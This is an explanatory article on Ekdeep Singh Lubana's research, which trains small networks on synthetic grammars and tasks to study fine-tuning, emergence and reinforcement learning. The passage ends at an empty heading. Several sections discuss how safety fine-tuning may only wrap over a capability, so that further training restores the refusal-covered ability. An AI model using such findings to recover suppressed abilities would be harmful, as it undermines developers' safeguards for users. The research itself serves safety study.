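# Ekdeep Singh Lubana's use of synthetic tasks to explain how neural networks learn

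## What Lubana studies, and the case for and against synthetic tasks

Ekdeep Singh Lubana is a machine-learning researcher who trains small neural networks on artificial data to find out how abilities arise during training and what further training does to them. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these weights a little at a time until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. For a large language model, the examples are a sizeable part of the text on the internet, which nobody has read in full. Lubana mostly uses examples that come from rules the researcher wrote, such as the grammar of an invented language. In such a synthetic task, the researcher knows the right answer to every question and exactly which examples the network was trained on.

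Lubana received a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of Michigan in 2024. The bibliography dblp lists papers from 2021 onwards with Robert Dick of Michigan and with Hidenori Tanaka, who leads a group at NTT Research, the Californian basic-research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. NTT Research (2024) announced a fellowship programme at Harvard's Center for Brain Science in a new field, the physics of intelligence. Lubana was an intern at the company at the time and later became a fellow of the programme. A year after that announcement, NTT Research (2025) named Lubana, Tanaka and Maya Okawa as the core of a new Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group. Lubana has since moved to Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

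Lubana's work is partly motivated by regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, describes Lubana's doctorate in a short biography, *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, as a study of critical points at which frameworks for regulating that risk can fail. For instance, a model may suddenly gain a capability, or a repair made after training may leave the fault in place. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) explain that sudden gains matter because risk-based regulation assumes that somebody can guess a system's capabilities in advance. Requiring tests for a dangerous skill does little good if the model gains that skill in the month of training after the last test.

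Lubana's own statements about method are brief. The speaker's note for *Formal Models for Sudden Learning of Capabilities in Neural Networks* (Lubana, 2025), a talk at the Indian Institute of Science, describes research that uses "model systems" to find and understand problems in aligning AI. In a later lecture, summarised in Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*, Lubana argued that interpretability has three levels of analysis, depending on what counts as an explanation, and again recommended a model-systems approach with roots in neuroscience. The fuller defence is in co-authored papers, so the position below is reconstructed from them and is one Lubana shares with Tanaka, Dick and others.

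### Grammars, compiled programs and ways of looking inside

Developers usually train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as making the model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. It also uses a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model's weights. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues, including Lubana as a joint first author, study fine-tuning with a rate that is often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining.

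To see what such training does, researchers have to examine more than the model's answers. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes long lists of numbers called activations through a stack of layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict some fact, such as how many times a letter has occurred so far. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, although the model may not use it. Researchers can get evidence about use by pruning, which means removing some weights or neurons. If one behaviour disappears and the rest survives, the removed parts were probably responsible for that behaviour.

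The artificial data often come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG. Three rules are enough to make one:

- S becomes A A, with probability 1
- A becomes x y, with probability 0.7
- A becomes z, with probability 0.3

The process starts with S, which becomes A A. If the random draw then turns the left-hand A into x y and the right-hand A into z, no capitals remain, so the process stops with the string xyz, which has probability 1 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The grammar can produce only three other strings: xyxy (0.49), zxy (0.21) and zz (0.09). A string such as xzy never occurs. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) gives the general definition, which has five parts: the symbols that appear in finished strings (here x, y and z), the symbols that still need expanding (S and A), the start symbol, the rules, and the probabilities,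 which must sum to 1 for each symbol that can be expanded. "Context-free" means that the possible replacements for A and their probabilities do not depend on its neighbours.

The network is trained only on the finished strings. The steps that produce each string form a tree, with S at the root and the visible letters as leaves. The As in between are hidden from the network, so an experimenter can test whether it has learned to represent them. If a rule can replace A with a sequence that contains A, strings can grow without limit, and an early choice can create dependencies between letters that end up far apart. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) gives these long-range dependencies as a reason to prefer PCFGs to simpler generators, but adds that PCFGs in general are hard to analyze exactly. Researchers therefore have to rely on experiments or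 restrict the grammars further.

The grammars used in research are larger than the toy above. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generate strings of hundreds of symbols with so much local ambiguity that parsing them requires dynamic programming, a procedure that solves short stretches first and combines the results. In Lubana and Kawaguchi's paper, the grammar generates strings of parts of speech, which the researchers then replace with words to make sentences like "Tall man slowly walked to short building". Jain and colleagues follow Allen-Zhu and Li's setup and add tasks to it. Two markers before each string specify the task, such as counting a given letter, and the correct answer follows the string. With the toy grammar, if the task is to count x in xyz, the answer is 1.

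A model trained this way may still fail to learn the task, or may learn it in an unexpected way. Jain and colleagues therefore also use Tracr, a software library that builds transformers without training. The researcher writes a short program using operations that a transformer can perform, and Tracr computes weights that implement it. One of their programs counts occurrences of a chosen letter. The resulting transformer certainly has this capability, so the experimenters can fine-tune it and see what happens to the counter. However, compiled weights may look little like trained ones. The grammar experiments address this limitation, because in them the model has to learn its capabilities through training, as a real one does.

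### Why use artificial data at all

Jain and colleagues explain that they use synthetic tasks because it is unclear what capabilities a commercial-scale language model has and what data it has seen. If a fine-tuned model stops doing something, fine-tuning may have destroyed the ability, or the model may never have had it and relied on a shortcut instead. These two cases are hard to tell apart without a record of what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

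Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, had the same difficulty with images. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, could produce some things that its training data lacked, but when they asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead. They write that the likely cause is a lack of pandas of different colours in the training data, but it is hard to be more certain when the dataset comes from the web. So they trained an image model on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, which makes eight combinations. Training on four of them is enough to show the model each property changing. If it then draws one of the other four, it cannot have copied the combination from an example.

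Control also lets an experimenter change one property of the data and leave the others alone. In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used route-finding as a simple model of reasoning to study why language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. A two-layer transformer received two points in a network of one-way links and had to decide whether a path connected them, either at once or after writing down the points along the way. Writing out the route helped. The researchers then capped the length of the routes in training, which nobody could do for every argument in a crawl of the web, and tested the model on longer routes. The benefit was larger when the cap was lower. They hypothesize that the model has to combine short routes it has already seen, which is easier one step at a time.

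Synthetic tasks also require less compute because they can be studied in small models. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compares network designs and finds that chance often hides the differences between them at the scale academic groups can manage, around 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion fragments of text. Synthetic tasks isolate one ability at a time, which makes these differences visible in much smaller models. A sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tests the resulting predictions on models of up to 8 billion weights. Small models also make it practical to repeat a run many times and check whether a result was an accident of the random starting weights.

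The method's aims are fairly modest. Jain and colleagues state that papers of this kind, including theirs, aim to develop concrete hypotheses on which others can base experiments or tools, not necessarily to explain accurately why large language models succeed. Okawa and colleagues compare their artificial task to the mice and fruit flies that neuroscientists study to find mechanisms they can later test in the human brain. They also warn against applying their observations directly to large generative models, just as nobody would treat patients based directly on a result in mice.

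This modesty protects the work from the easy criticism that its tasks are only toys, but the hard part, testing the hypotheses on large models, remains. Until someone does that, a precise result about triangles has been shown to hold only for triangles.

### In what sense this is physics

Tanaka's group describes its subject as a branch of physics. In *Natural Science of Artificial Intelligence for Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient AI*, Tanaka compares AI with steam power. The first commercially successful steam engine dates from 1712, and Watt's engine triggered the industrial revolution in 1776, but thermodynamics began only in 1824, with the military engineer Sadi Carnot. People had working engines for more than a century before they had a theory of them, and Tanaka suggests that ChatGPT may mark a similar moment. The group hopes to find fairly general laws, and its current web page, NTT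 Research's *PAI Lab*, gives Newton's F = ma as the model. Tanaka's thesis is that brains and artificial networks develop shared mechanisms because they face similar tasks and data in the same physical world.

Some of Tanaka's earlier work is more strictly physics. It treats the weights as moving bodies, the learning rule as kinetic energy and the error as potential energy, and derives equations for how certain combinations of weights change during training. Lubana's papers borrow less from physics, and they borrow different ideas. The percolation paper models sudden learning with the mathematics of how scattered links join into one large cluster.

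In *Physics of AI*, a Microsoft Research talk, Bubeck describes the physicist's approach as exploring phenomena through controlled experiments and building theories from toy mathematical models, using reasoning that need not be fully rigorous. His experimental example is *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, in which transformers learn to solve simple systems of equations. His mathematical example is an analysis of how a two-layer network develops units that act as thresholds. Bubeck uses "physics" to mean this informal way of working, which involves no claim about brains.

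Zeyuan Allen-Zhu uses the word more ambitiously. In the abstract for the ICML tutorial *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu divides intelligence into dimensions such as language structure, knowledge and reasoning, proposes synthetic pretraining data for each, and aims to discover "universal laws of all LLMs". Allen-Zhu also wants to use this work to build better models. The 2025 instalment introduces Canon layers, small connections that mix information between neighbouring words, and suggests that synthetic tasks may predict how future designs will behave.

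All of these researchers choose the data themselves, keep the models small enough to analyse in detail, and prefer a simple explanation to a complete one. They disagree about what the results are for. Allen-Zhu looks for laws and designs that hold at full scale, while Jain and colleagues, including Lubana, promise only hypotheses. Tanaka's programme combines both views, since it aims at universal principles but also produces papers that warn against applying results directly to large models. Those warnings are a safer basis for judging the experiments than the steam engine analogy.

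The forum post *thoughts on learning mechanics* criticizes the analogy with physics. It argues that deep learning is in many ways the opposite of physics, where people usually find the limiting cases first and the general law later, as they found Newton's second law before special relativity. With neural networks the general law is, in a sense, already known, because programmers wrote the training procedure and can record every weight and every error. This objection seems right, but it weakens the grander claims about undiscovered laws more than the case for synthetic tasks. Nobody has written down the structure of natural text, and a synthetic task replaces that text with data whose structure is known.

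### What a designed task can hide

The worry with that replacement is that when researchers write the structure of the data themselves, the structure they find in the network may only reflect their own assumptions. If a linear probe finds a hidden A in a model trained on the three-rule grammar above, this shows that a transformer can learn a pattern somebody planted, but not that English is made of such patterns or that a model of English represents them.

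The scoring of a synthetic task can cause problems, as its data can. Okawa and colleagues report that the ability to combine shape, colour and size appears suddenly, because success at the combination depends on multiplying success at the parts. But they also define accuracy as the product of the probabilities that the shape, the colour and the size are each correct. If each probability is 0.5, the score is 0.125, and if each is 0.9, the score is about 0.73. Three smooth improvements will therefore look like one late, steep improvement whatever the network is doing inside, so some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. The definition is reasonable, since a picture of a small blue triangle has to be small, blue and triangular, and the score alone would not have produced their other finding that combinations closer to the training examples are learned earlier. Khona and colleagues also build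 in part of their result, by assuming a model with perfect basic skills, so that every failure in their setup counts as a failure of planning. They state this assumption openly and justify it by saying that failures of skill are the trivial case, but it means the experiment can't measure how often real models fail because they lack skill.

Defenders can answer that the training data do not fully determine what a network learns. Khona and colleagues drew each training route at random from all the routes between two points, yet the trained model preferred the shortest, a preference nobody had built into the task. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers to apply several functions in a row. They found that the attention layers, which move information between positions, selected the function, and the feed-forward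 layers carried it out. The task required some division of labour, but not this particular one.

The answer has merit, but results of this kind can depend on details of the setup. One example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Lubana said in the 2025 talk that the precise training configuration can lead a network to fundamentally different algorithms for the same task, so the behaviour earlier papers described may not be universal. Researchers could only have discovered this in a controlled setting, but it also gives them reason to distrust results from any single one.

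A different problem is that natural data mix many tasks together. In the grammar experiments of Jain and colleagues, markers at the start of each example name the task, and no two tasks have different correct answers for the same input. Ordinary text has no such markers. A paragraph of a court judgment involves grammar, arithmetic, legal knowledge and some sense of what people want at once, and the weights used for one of these may interfere with another. A result about one skill in isolation could therefore fail in a real model, and experiments on that skill alone would not reveal the failure, however careful they were.

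Newer work has begun to restore some of the complexity that simple synthetic tasks leave out. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), with Lubana as last author, ask what a large model can learn that a small one cannot. They first argue from the known relation between model size and error, then train models on a synthetic mixture of tasks. The tasks compete for neurons, and in smaller models the neurons go to the frequent or simple tasks. This kind of interference cannot appear when a model learns only one task. The mixture answers the objection only in part, because the researchers still chose the tasks and their frequencies, and skills in natural text may not be as clearly separated as the designed tasks are.

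The comparison with laboratory animals has the same weakness. Mice and humans share ancestors, which gives biologists some reason to expect shared mechanisms before any experiment. A small transformer and a large one share a design and a training rule, which also gives some reason to expect shared mechanisms, but their training data share only the features the researcher thought to include.

### Predict, intervene, design

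In the conference paper *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for the science of AI as a whole, which can also be applied to work on synthetic tasks. They argue that the field treats models as finished objects and patches whatever goes wrong. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without correcting the model's bias. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, which requires studying training.

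They would measure progress by how well researchers can predict, intervene in and design the results of training. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model from its training setup before the run ends, and ideally before it begins. Scaling laws already do this for a model's average error, but nothing comparable exists for most capabilities or biases. Intervention means noticing during training that a run is heading toward an undesirable result and redirecting it. Design, the hardest of the three, means choosing the properties in advance and building a training procedure that reliably produces them. Biderman and colleagues consider these abilities signs of understanding but not sufficient for it, since one can predict by fitting a curve to old runs without knowing what produces the curve.

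Biderman and colleagues do not oppose synthetic tasks. They favour varying the training conditions and comparing the outcomes, and their examples of this method include work by Okawa and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu. They cite this work among results showing that models can systematically combine only concepts that appeared in diverse contexts during training. They also ask that an interpretation predict how a model behaves when the data change in a way that keeps the supposed mechanism but breaks the shortcuts. A researcher who wrote the data can make such a change quickly.

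One of their open problems is nonetheless especially relevant to this work. They ask whether the structure an analyst finds inside a network belongs to the surface of the data, the model's processing, or the researchers' own minds. They ask this about interpretability in general, but the question is more acute for synthetic tasks because researchers invented the structure of the data.

By the same standard, prediction inside a synthetic task has some value, but not much, and intervention there is easy because the researcher controls everything they might want to change. The important test is to predict the behavior of a model whose data someone else assembled. Jain and colleagues' account of fine-tuning at least makes a prediction that can be tested this way. If fine-tuning mostly puts a thin wrapper over an old capability, then a little further training on the old kind of data should quickly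 restore that capability, which anyone who can train the model can check.

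## Whether fine-tuning removes a capability or only covers it

When fine-tuning stops a language model from doing something, it may have removed the ability by rewriting the weights behind it, or it may have made a small change that keeps the ability from showing. The model's answers look the same in both cases. The difference matters for safety because later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose could accidentally uncover a dangerous ability that had only been covered.

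In 2023 Jain and colleagues argued that fine-tuning usually covers a capability rather than removing it. In their experiments, fine-tuning rarely altered the capability itself and usually added a small, localized change on top, which they call a wrapper. They made this claim only for small updates on small datasets, which matters when comparing it with later work that seems to contradict it.

### What it means to have a capability

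The argument depends on an unusual definition of a capability. Jain and colleagues split each input into an identifier, which specifies the task, and the data to perform it on. In the counting tasks, the markers at the start are the identifier and the string is the data. A capability is a function that maps the data to the right answer. A model has that capability if, for every input with the matching identifier, a linear readout of some layer's activations gives the right answer. The definition is deliberately limited to those inputs, because an 8-bit adder can add even though it fails on longer numbers.

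Under this definition, a model that always answers wrongly still has the capability if the right answer can be read halfway through the network. This makes it easier to show that a capability has survived than it would be under the ordinary meaning of the word. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Experiments that delete neurons or retrain the model are therefore stronger evidence than those that only use linear probes.

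The second definition concerns how useful an old capability is for a new task. Suppose fine-tuning can add a step g after the old function f, giving g(f(x)), and the result is right on every fine-tuning example. The capability is strongly relevant if the result would also be right on all the other inputs the task might include, and weakly relevant if it works only on the fine-tuning examples. For the task of continuing a film review in the same spirit, recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is weakly relevant, since they often go with bad reviews, but a review that begins by calling a film "definitely not bad" may be a warm one. When the old capability is only weakly relevant and g is located in a few identifiable parts of the network, g is the wrapper.

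All this assumes that the model already has some relevant capability. Jain and colleagues think a model pretrained on a huge body of text is unlikely to lack one.

### Counting one letter by counting another

The main experiment used a transformer with about three million weights, which learned to count letters in strings from a PCFG, among other tasks. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count only b. They rigged 0, 50, 80 or 100% of the fine-tuning strings so that b occurred exactly once more than a. On a rigged string, the model can count a (f) and add one (g) instead of counting b.

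They also varied how often the model had practised each letter in pretraining, which decides whether it already has a better option than the shortcut:

| Pretraining mix | Count a | Count b | Count c | Accuracy on b before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 27.1% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 0% | 99.9% |
| High | 50% | 30% | 20% | 99.9% |

Most of the analysis compares two learning rates, a tenth and a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining.

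When every fine-tuning string was rigged, the low-mix model learned only the shortcut. After 10,000 steps, it was right on nearly all rigged test strings and on fewer than 2% of ordinary ones. The high-mix model could already count b almost perfectly, but it also drifted towards the shortcut, and its accuracy on ordinary strings fell to between 16 and 74%, depending on the learning rate. When 20% of the fine-tuning strings were ordinary, the high-mix model kept counting b properly. So a good existing skill protects against a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of the fine-tuning data.

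The low-mix model now appeared unable to count a. To test this, Jain and colleagues calculated which neurons did most to raise the error on that old task, and deleted them. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the old skill, and accuracy on the new task fell accordingly. This is the best evidence in the paper. Deleting a few neurons cannot create a counting procedure, so the procedure must already have been there. In a model compiled with Tracr to count a and then fine-tuned on rigged strings, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60 points.

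Linear probes gave similar results. In most settings, they could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model, at about the same layers as before fine-tuning. They did noticeably worse only when the capability was weakly relevant and the learning rate was the higher of the two.

The third test was reverse fine-tuning, which trains the model on its original task again, at an even lower learning rate than the fine-tuning used. The model recovered the old skill in 100 to 1,000 steps with a strongly relevant capability, and in about 3,000 with a weakly relevant one. The baseline, a model pretrained to count b and then fine-tuned to count a, needed 4,500. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest, and it comes from the weakly relevant case, where the wrapper is supposed to be. The step counts understate the difference somewhat, because the baseline reached full accuracy only at the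 higher learning rate. The skill also returned quickly after a harsher treatment, in which the researchers trained the model to give the number of b's whenever the task was to count a.

### When fine-tuning does change the computation

Compiled models have readable attention patterns, which show the positions a layer draws information from. At a low learning rate, the model compiled to count a's still attended to a's after fine-tuning. The exception came at a higher rate with no rigged strings, where the model began to attend to b's, so it had learned something new. With only rigged strings, it kept attending to a's even at the higher rate. Jain and colleagues could still revive the old skill in the model that had learned to attend to b's, but not when they raised the learning rate tenfold again.

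The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the learning rate in a second compiled model, which finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and reading off the fifth. The researchers fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank. At the lowest rate, the model kept the sorting step, changed only the reading step, and reached 91% accuracy without any shortcut in the data. At the highest rate, a thousand times larger, it reached 99% but the sorting was disrupted. Fine-tuning can therefore produce the same new behaviour by changing an old procedure slightly or heavily, and accuracy alone is not enough to determine which happened.

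### Stories without twists

To test the idea on something closer to natural language, Jain and colleagues pretrained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that lists features such as dialogue or a twist. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then fine-tuned them to write twists again, and used a classifier to measure how often twists came back. The control was a model pretrained on no stories with twists.

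One method removed all twist stories from the fine-tuning data, but those models still wrote twists in 44 or 69% of their stories, depending on the learning rate, before any reversal. Their quick recovery is therefore weak evidence about whether fine-tuning removed the capability. A better comparison is a method that also put the twist instruction on stories without twists, so that the model learned to ignore it. These models began at 12%, the same as the control.

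| Share of stories with a twist | Before reversal | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False twist labels, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| False twist labels, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster, but the figures are rough. The classifier was 92% accurate, so 12% may really be close to zero. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which may mean that each came from sixteen stories. If so, the lead after 30 steps was two to four stories. The models' prediction error on twist stories is firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, it fell to a level that the control never reached. Probes also detected twists almost as well after fine-tuning as before, although recognizing a twist is a different skill from writing one.

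### What safety training changes inside a model

A year later, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) applied the wrapper idea to a more practical case in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, which studied how models learn to refuse. Their synthetic task is based on the observation that verbs and objects usually aren't dangerous on their own. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. They combined operations with strings from a PCFG, labelled certain combinations unsafe, and trained a small transformer to output a single null symbol for those and carry out the operation for the rest.

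They compared three methods of safety fine-tuning. Supervised training shows the model preferred answers, direct preference optimization trains it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and unlearning pushes it away from rejected ones. Under all three, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and the stronger methods moved the clusters further apart.

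The cause was a small change in the weights. If W is a weight matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change, then an input x to that layer now produces

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

Jain and colleagues found that the extra term ΔWx pointed mostly in directions that W could not produce by itself. It was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. Safety training had in effect added a new signal that switches on for unsafe requests. They then tested this by scaling the change, using W + αΔW. As α rose from 0 to 1, the clusters separated. Raising α above 1 made the supervised model's refusals more robust without harming its performance on safe inputs.

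This resembles a wrapper, since the change is small and leaves ordinary behaviour alone. But it doesn't establish that the model retains every capability the refusal covers, because the geometry of ΔW shows what training added and shows little about what else the model can still do.

To test whether real models behave similarly, the researchers ran 500 safe and unsafe instructions through Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, two open models from Meta. In the chat versions, the activations for safe and unsafe instructions separated much as they had in the synthetic task. But the researchers compared the chat versions with the pretrained ones, and the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, so safety training may not explain all of the separation.

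### Supervised fine-tuning since then

According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dominant view is that fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. The paper reviews evidence that about a thousand examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant, and that the largest changes are in words that carry style. The view is reasonable for fine-tuning that teaches a model to be polite, but this evidence is of little use for judging fine-tuning that has to teach a new skill.

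Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies often chose tasks the model had already mastered, where fine-tuning can do little except strengthen what exists. They took arithmetic and other mathematical tasks on which models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights did badly at first. Before and after fine-tuning, they identified the circuit for each task, meaning the components that matter for it and the connections between them. The components stayed largely the same, but the connections changed two to three times as much. Part of that ratio may come from the method of counting, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its important connections does. Even so, connections changed across the middle layers, so fine-tuning did more than add a thin covering to the existing circuit.

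Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a practical version of the same problem in *Beyond Static Interpretability*. Some engineers look for the neurons that matter for a task and then fine-tune only those. Chen and colleagues report that, for tasks new to the model, the neurons found beforehand differ drastically from those that matter after fine-tuning, as one would expect if the model had no relevant capability to wrap. Neither result refutes the counting experiment, but both cast some doubt on the starting assumption it needs to apply to fine-tuning in general.

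A third study casts doubt on how targeted the changes are. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on four separate tasks. The activations barely moved, with a cosine similarity to the originals of at least 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Chopra then broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, which represents them as a combination of a few interpretable features out of many thousands. The similarity between these representations fell as low as 0.557, and some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task. The autoencoder may exaggerate the change, because it sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a slight shift can turn a feature on or off. The study covers only one small model, so it is mostly a warning that similar activations don't prove nothing else changed.

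### Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities

Jain and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which has since become central to training models for mathematics and programming. In this method, the model produces its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers now ask the same question about reinforcement learning that Jain and colleagues asked about fine-tuning in 2023, but they usually test it by giving the original model many attempts at a problem and checking whether it ever succeeds.

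The measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on one attempt, but has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64. If training raises p to 50%, the model becomes much more useful, but it hasn't gained the ability to solve a problem it could never solve before.

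Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several model families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's correct answers to 25 very hard questions, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them.

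Later results on mathematics and similar tasks mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training, and finds that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, first-attempt accuracy rose about two points while success within 64 attempts fell about three. But the first paper also describes a run that continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, and accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which the paper counts as a modest but real gain in reasoning. Short runs may therefore understate what longer ones can do.

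The evidence is different for agents, models that act over several steps with tools such as a search engine. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. Out of 100 test questions, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence is firmer that reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. It solved nine questions that supervised fine-tuning did not, and failed one that supervised fine-tuning solved. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the number of solvable questions from 77 to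 73. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect, with a trained search agent doing better in two attempts than the original did in sixteen. However, the original models in the study by Yue and colleagues often needed far more than sixteen attempts to catch up.

Whether training adds capabilities does not depend simply on whether it uses reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, typically a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, widened the range of problems the model could solve. Like the agent experiments, distillation draws on information from outside the model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues similarly that reward alone mostly changes how likely a model is to do things it can already do, and that new capabilities come when training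 combines reward with search, interaction or new information.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that this question can't be answered without knowing what the model could do beforehand. Qu distinguishes between whether a model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a whole solution by itself, which a single accuracy score doesn't separate. In synthetic tasks with three small language models, some could do every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution and so never earned a reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on how to combine the steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

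## Whether sudden gains in capability can be explained and predicted

A language model acquires most of its capabilities in pretraining, and some of them seem to arrive all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one benchmark cited in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

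Researchers disagree about what these sudden gains are. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that they come from how researchers measure performance. Lubana and several co-authors think that a real jump happens when a model learns some structure in its data. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found that chance partly determines when a model gains an ability, and sometimes whether it does. Each explanation may be right for some cases.

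### Jumps that come from the scoring

Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 60% of the time, independently, it scores about 8%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays low and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used scores that give partial credit. According to Quanta Magazine, models measured this way got more of the digits right in addition problems as they grew, with no sudden jump.

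Lubana and colleagues call this claim credible but incomplete. One of their objections is to a metric that averages the distance between each digit of an answer and the correct digit. For 10 + 11 = 21, the answer 22 is wrong by 1 and the answer 11 is wrong by 10, but the metric rates them equally because each has a single digit that is off by one. (The paper gives both scores as 1. Its formula gives 0.5, but the argument only needs the scores to be equal.) A smooth metric can therefore show progress that has little to do with learning to add. But the example doesn't show that a better metric would show a sudden jump, because the ordinary difference between two numbers distinguishes 22 from 11 and is just as continuous.

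Their other objections are stronger. Sudden improvements also occur in continuous measures, such as the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of the language model BERT and the squared error of a transformer on a regression task. Schaeffer and colleagues also assumed that the error on each individual token, or fragment of text, falls smoothly with scale. The average error over many tokens does fall smoothly, but an average can be smooth even when its parts jump at different times, and later work by Schaeffer and others found such jumps. So the scoring explains only some sudden gains.

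### Skills that multiply

The earlier account by Okawa and colleagues uses nearly the same arithmetic as Schaeffer's but draws a different lesson. For a small blue triangle, they multiplied the scores for size, colour and shape, so the result stayed low until all three were good. They also plotted an additive score, which rose smoothly, and called that smoothness deceptive. Schaeffer and colleagues would presumably call the sudden rise in the multiplied score deceptive. The multiplied score is the better guide to whether the model can do the task, but the separate scores are more useful for predicting the jump.

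In the experiment, the model's slowness in learning colour delayed the rest of its progress. It could draw roughly the right shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but it kept drawing mostly in red, the most common colour in training, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw blue in combinations that differed from a training example in one property. It could draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two properties, around the fortieth.

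Okawa and colleagues add a simple model of the process. If a model has probability p of learning each component skill at every step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all n of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p at 1%, this probability reaches 90% after about 230 steps for one skill, 335 for three and 454 for ten. Adding components therefore delays the composite ability only modestly. It also slows the climb from 10% to 90%, which takes about 220 steps for one skill and nearly 300 for ten. The ten-part ability looks sudden mainly because it is almost absent for the first 150 steps.

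### Capabilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

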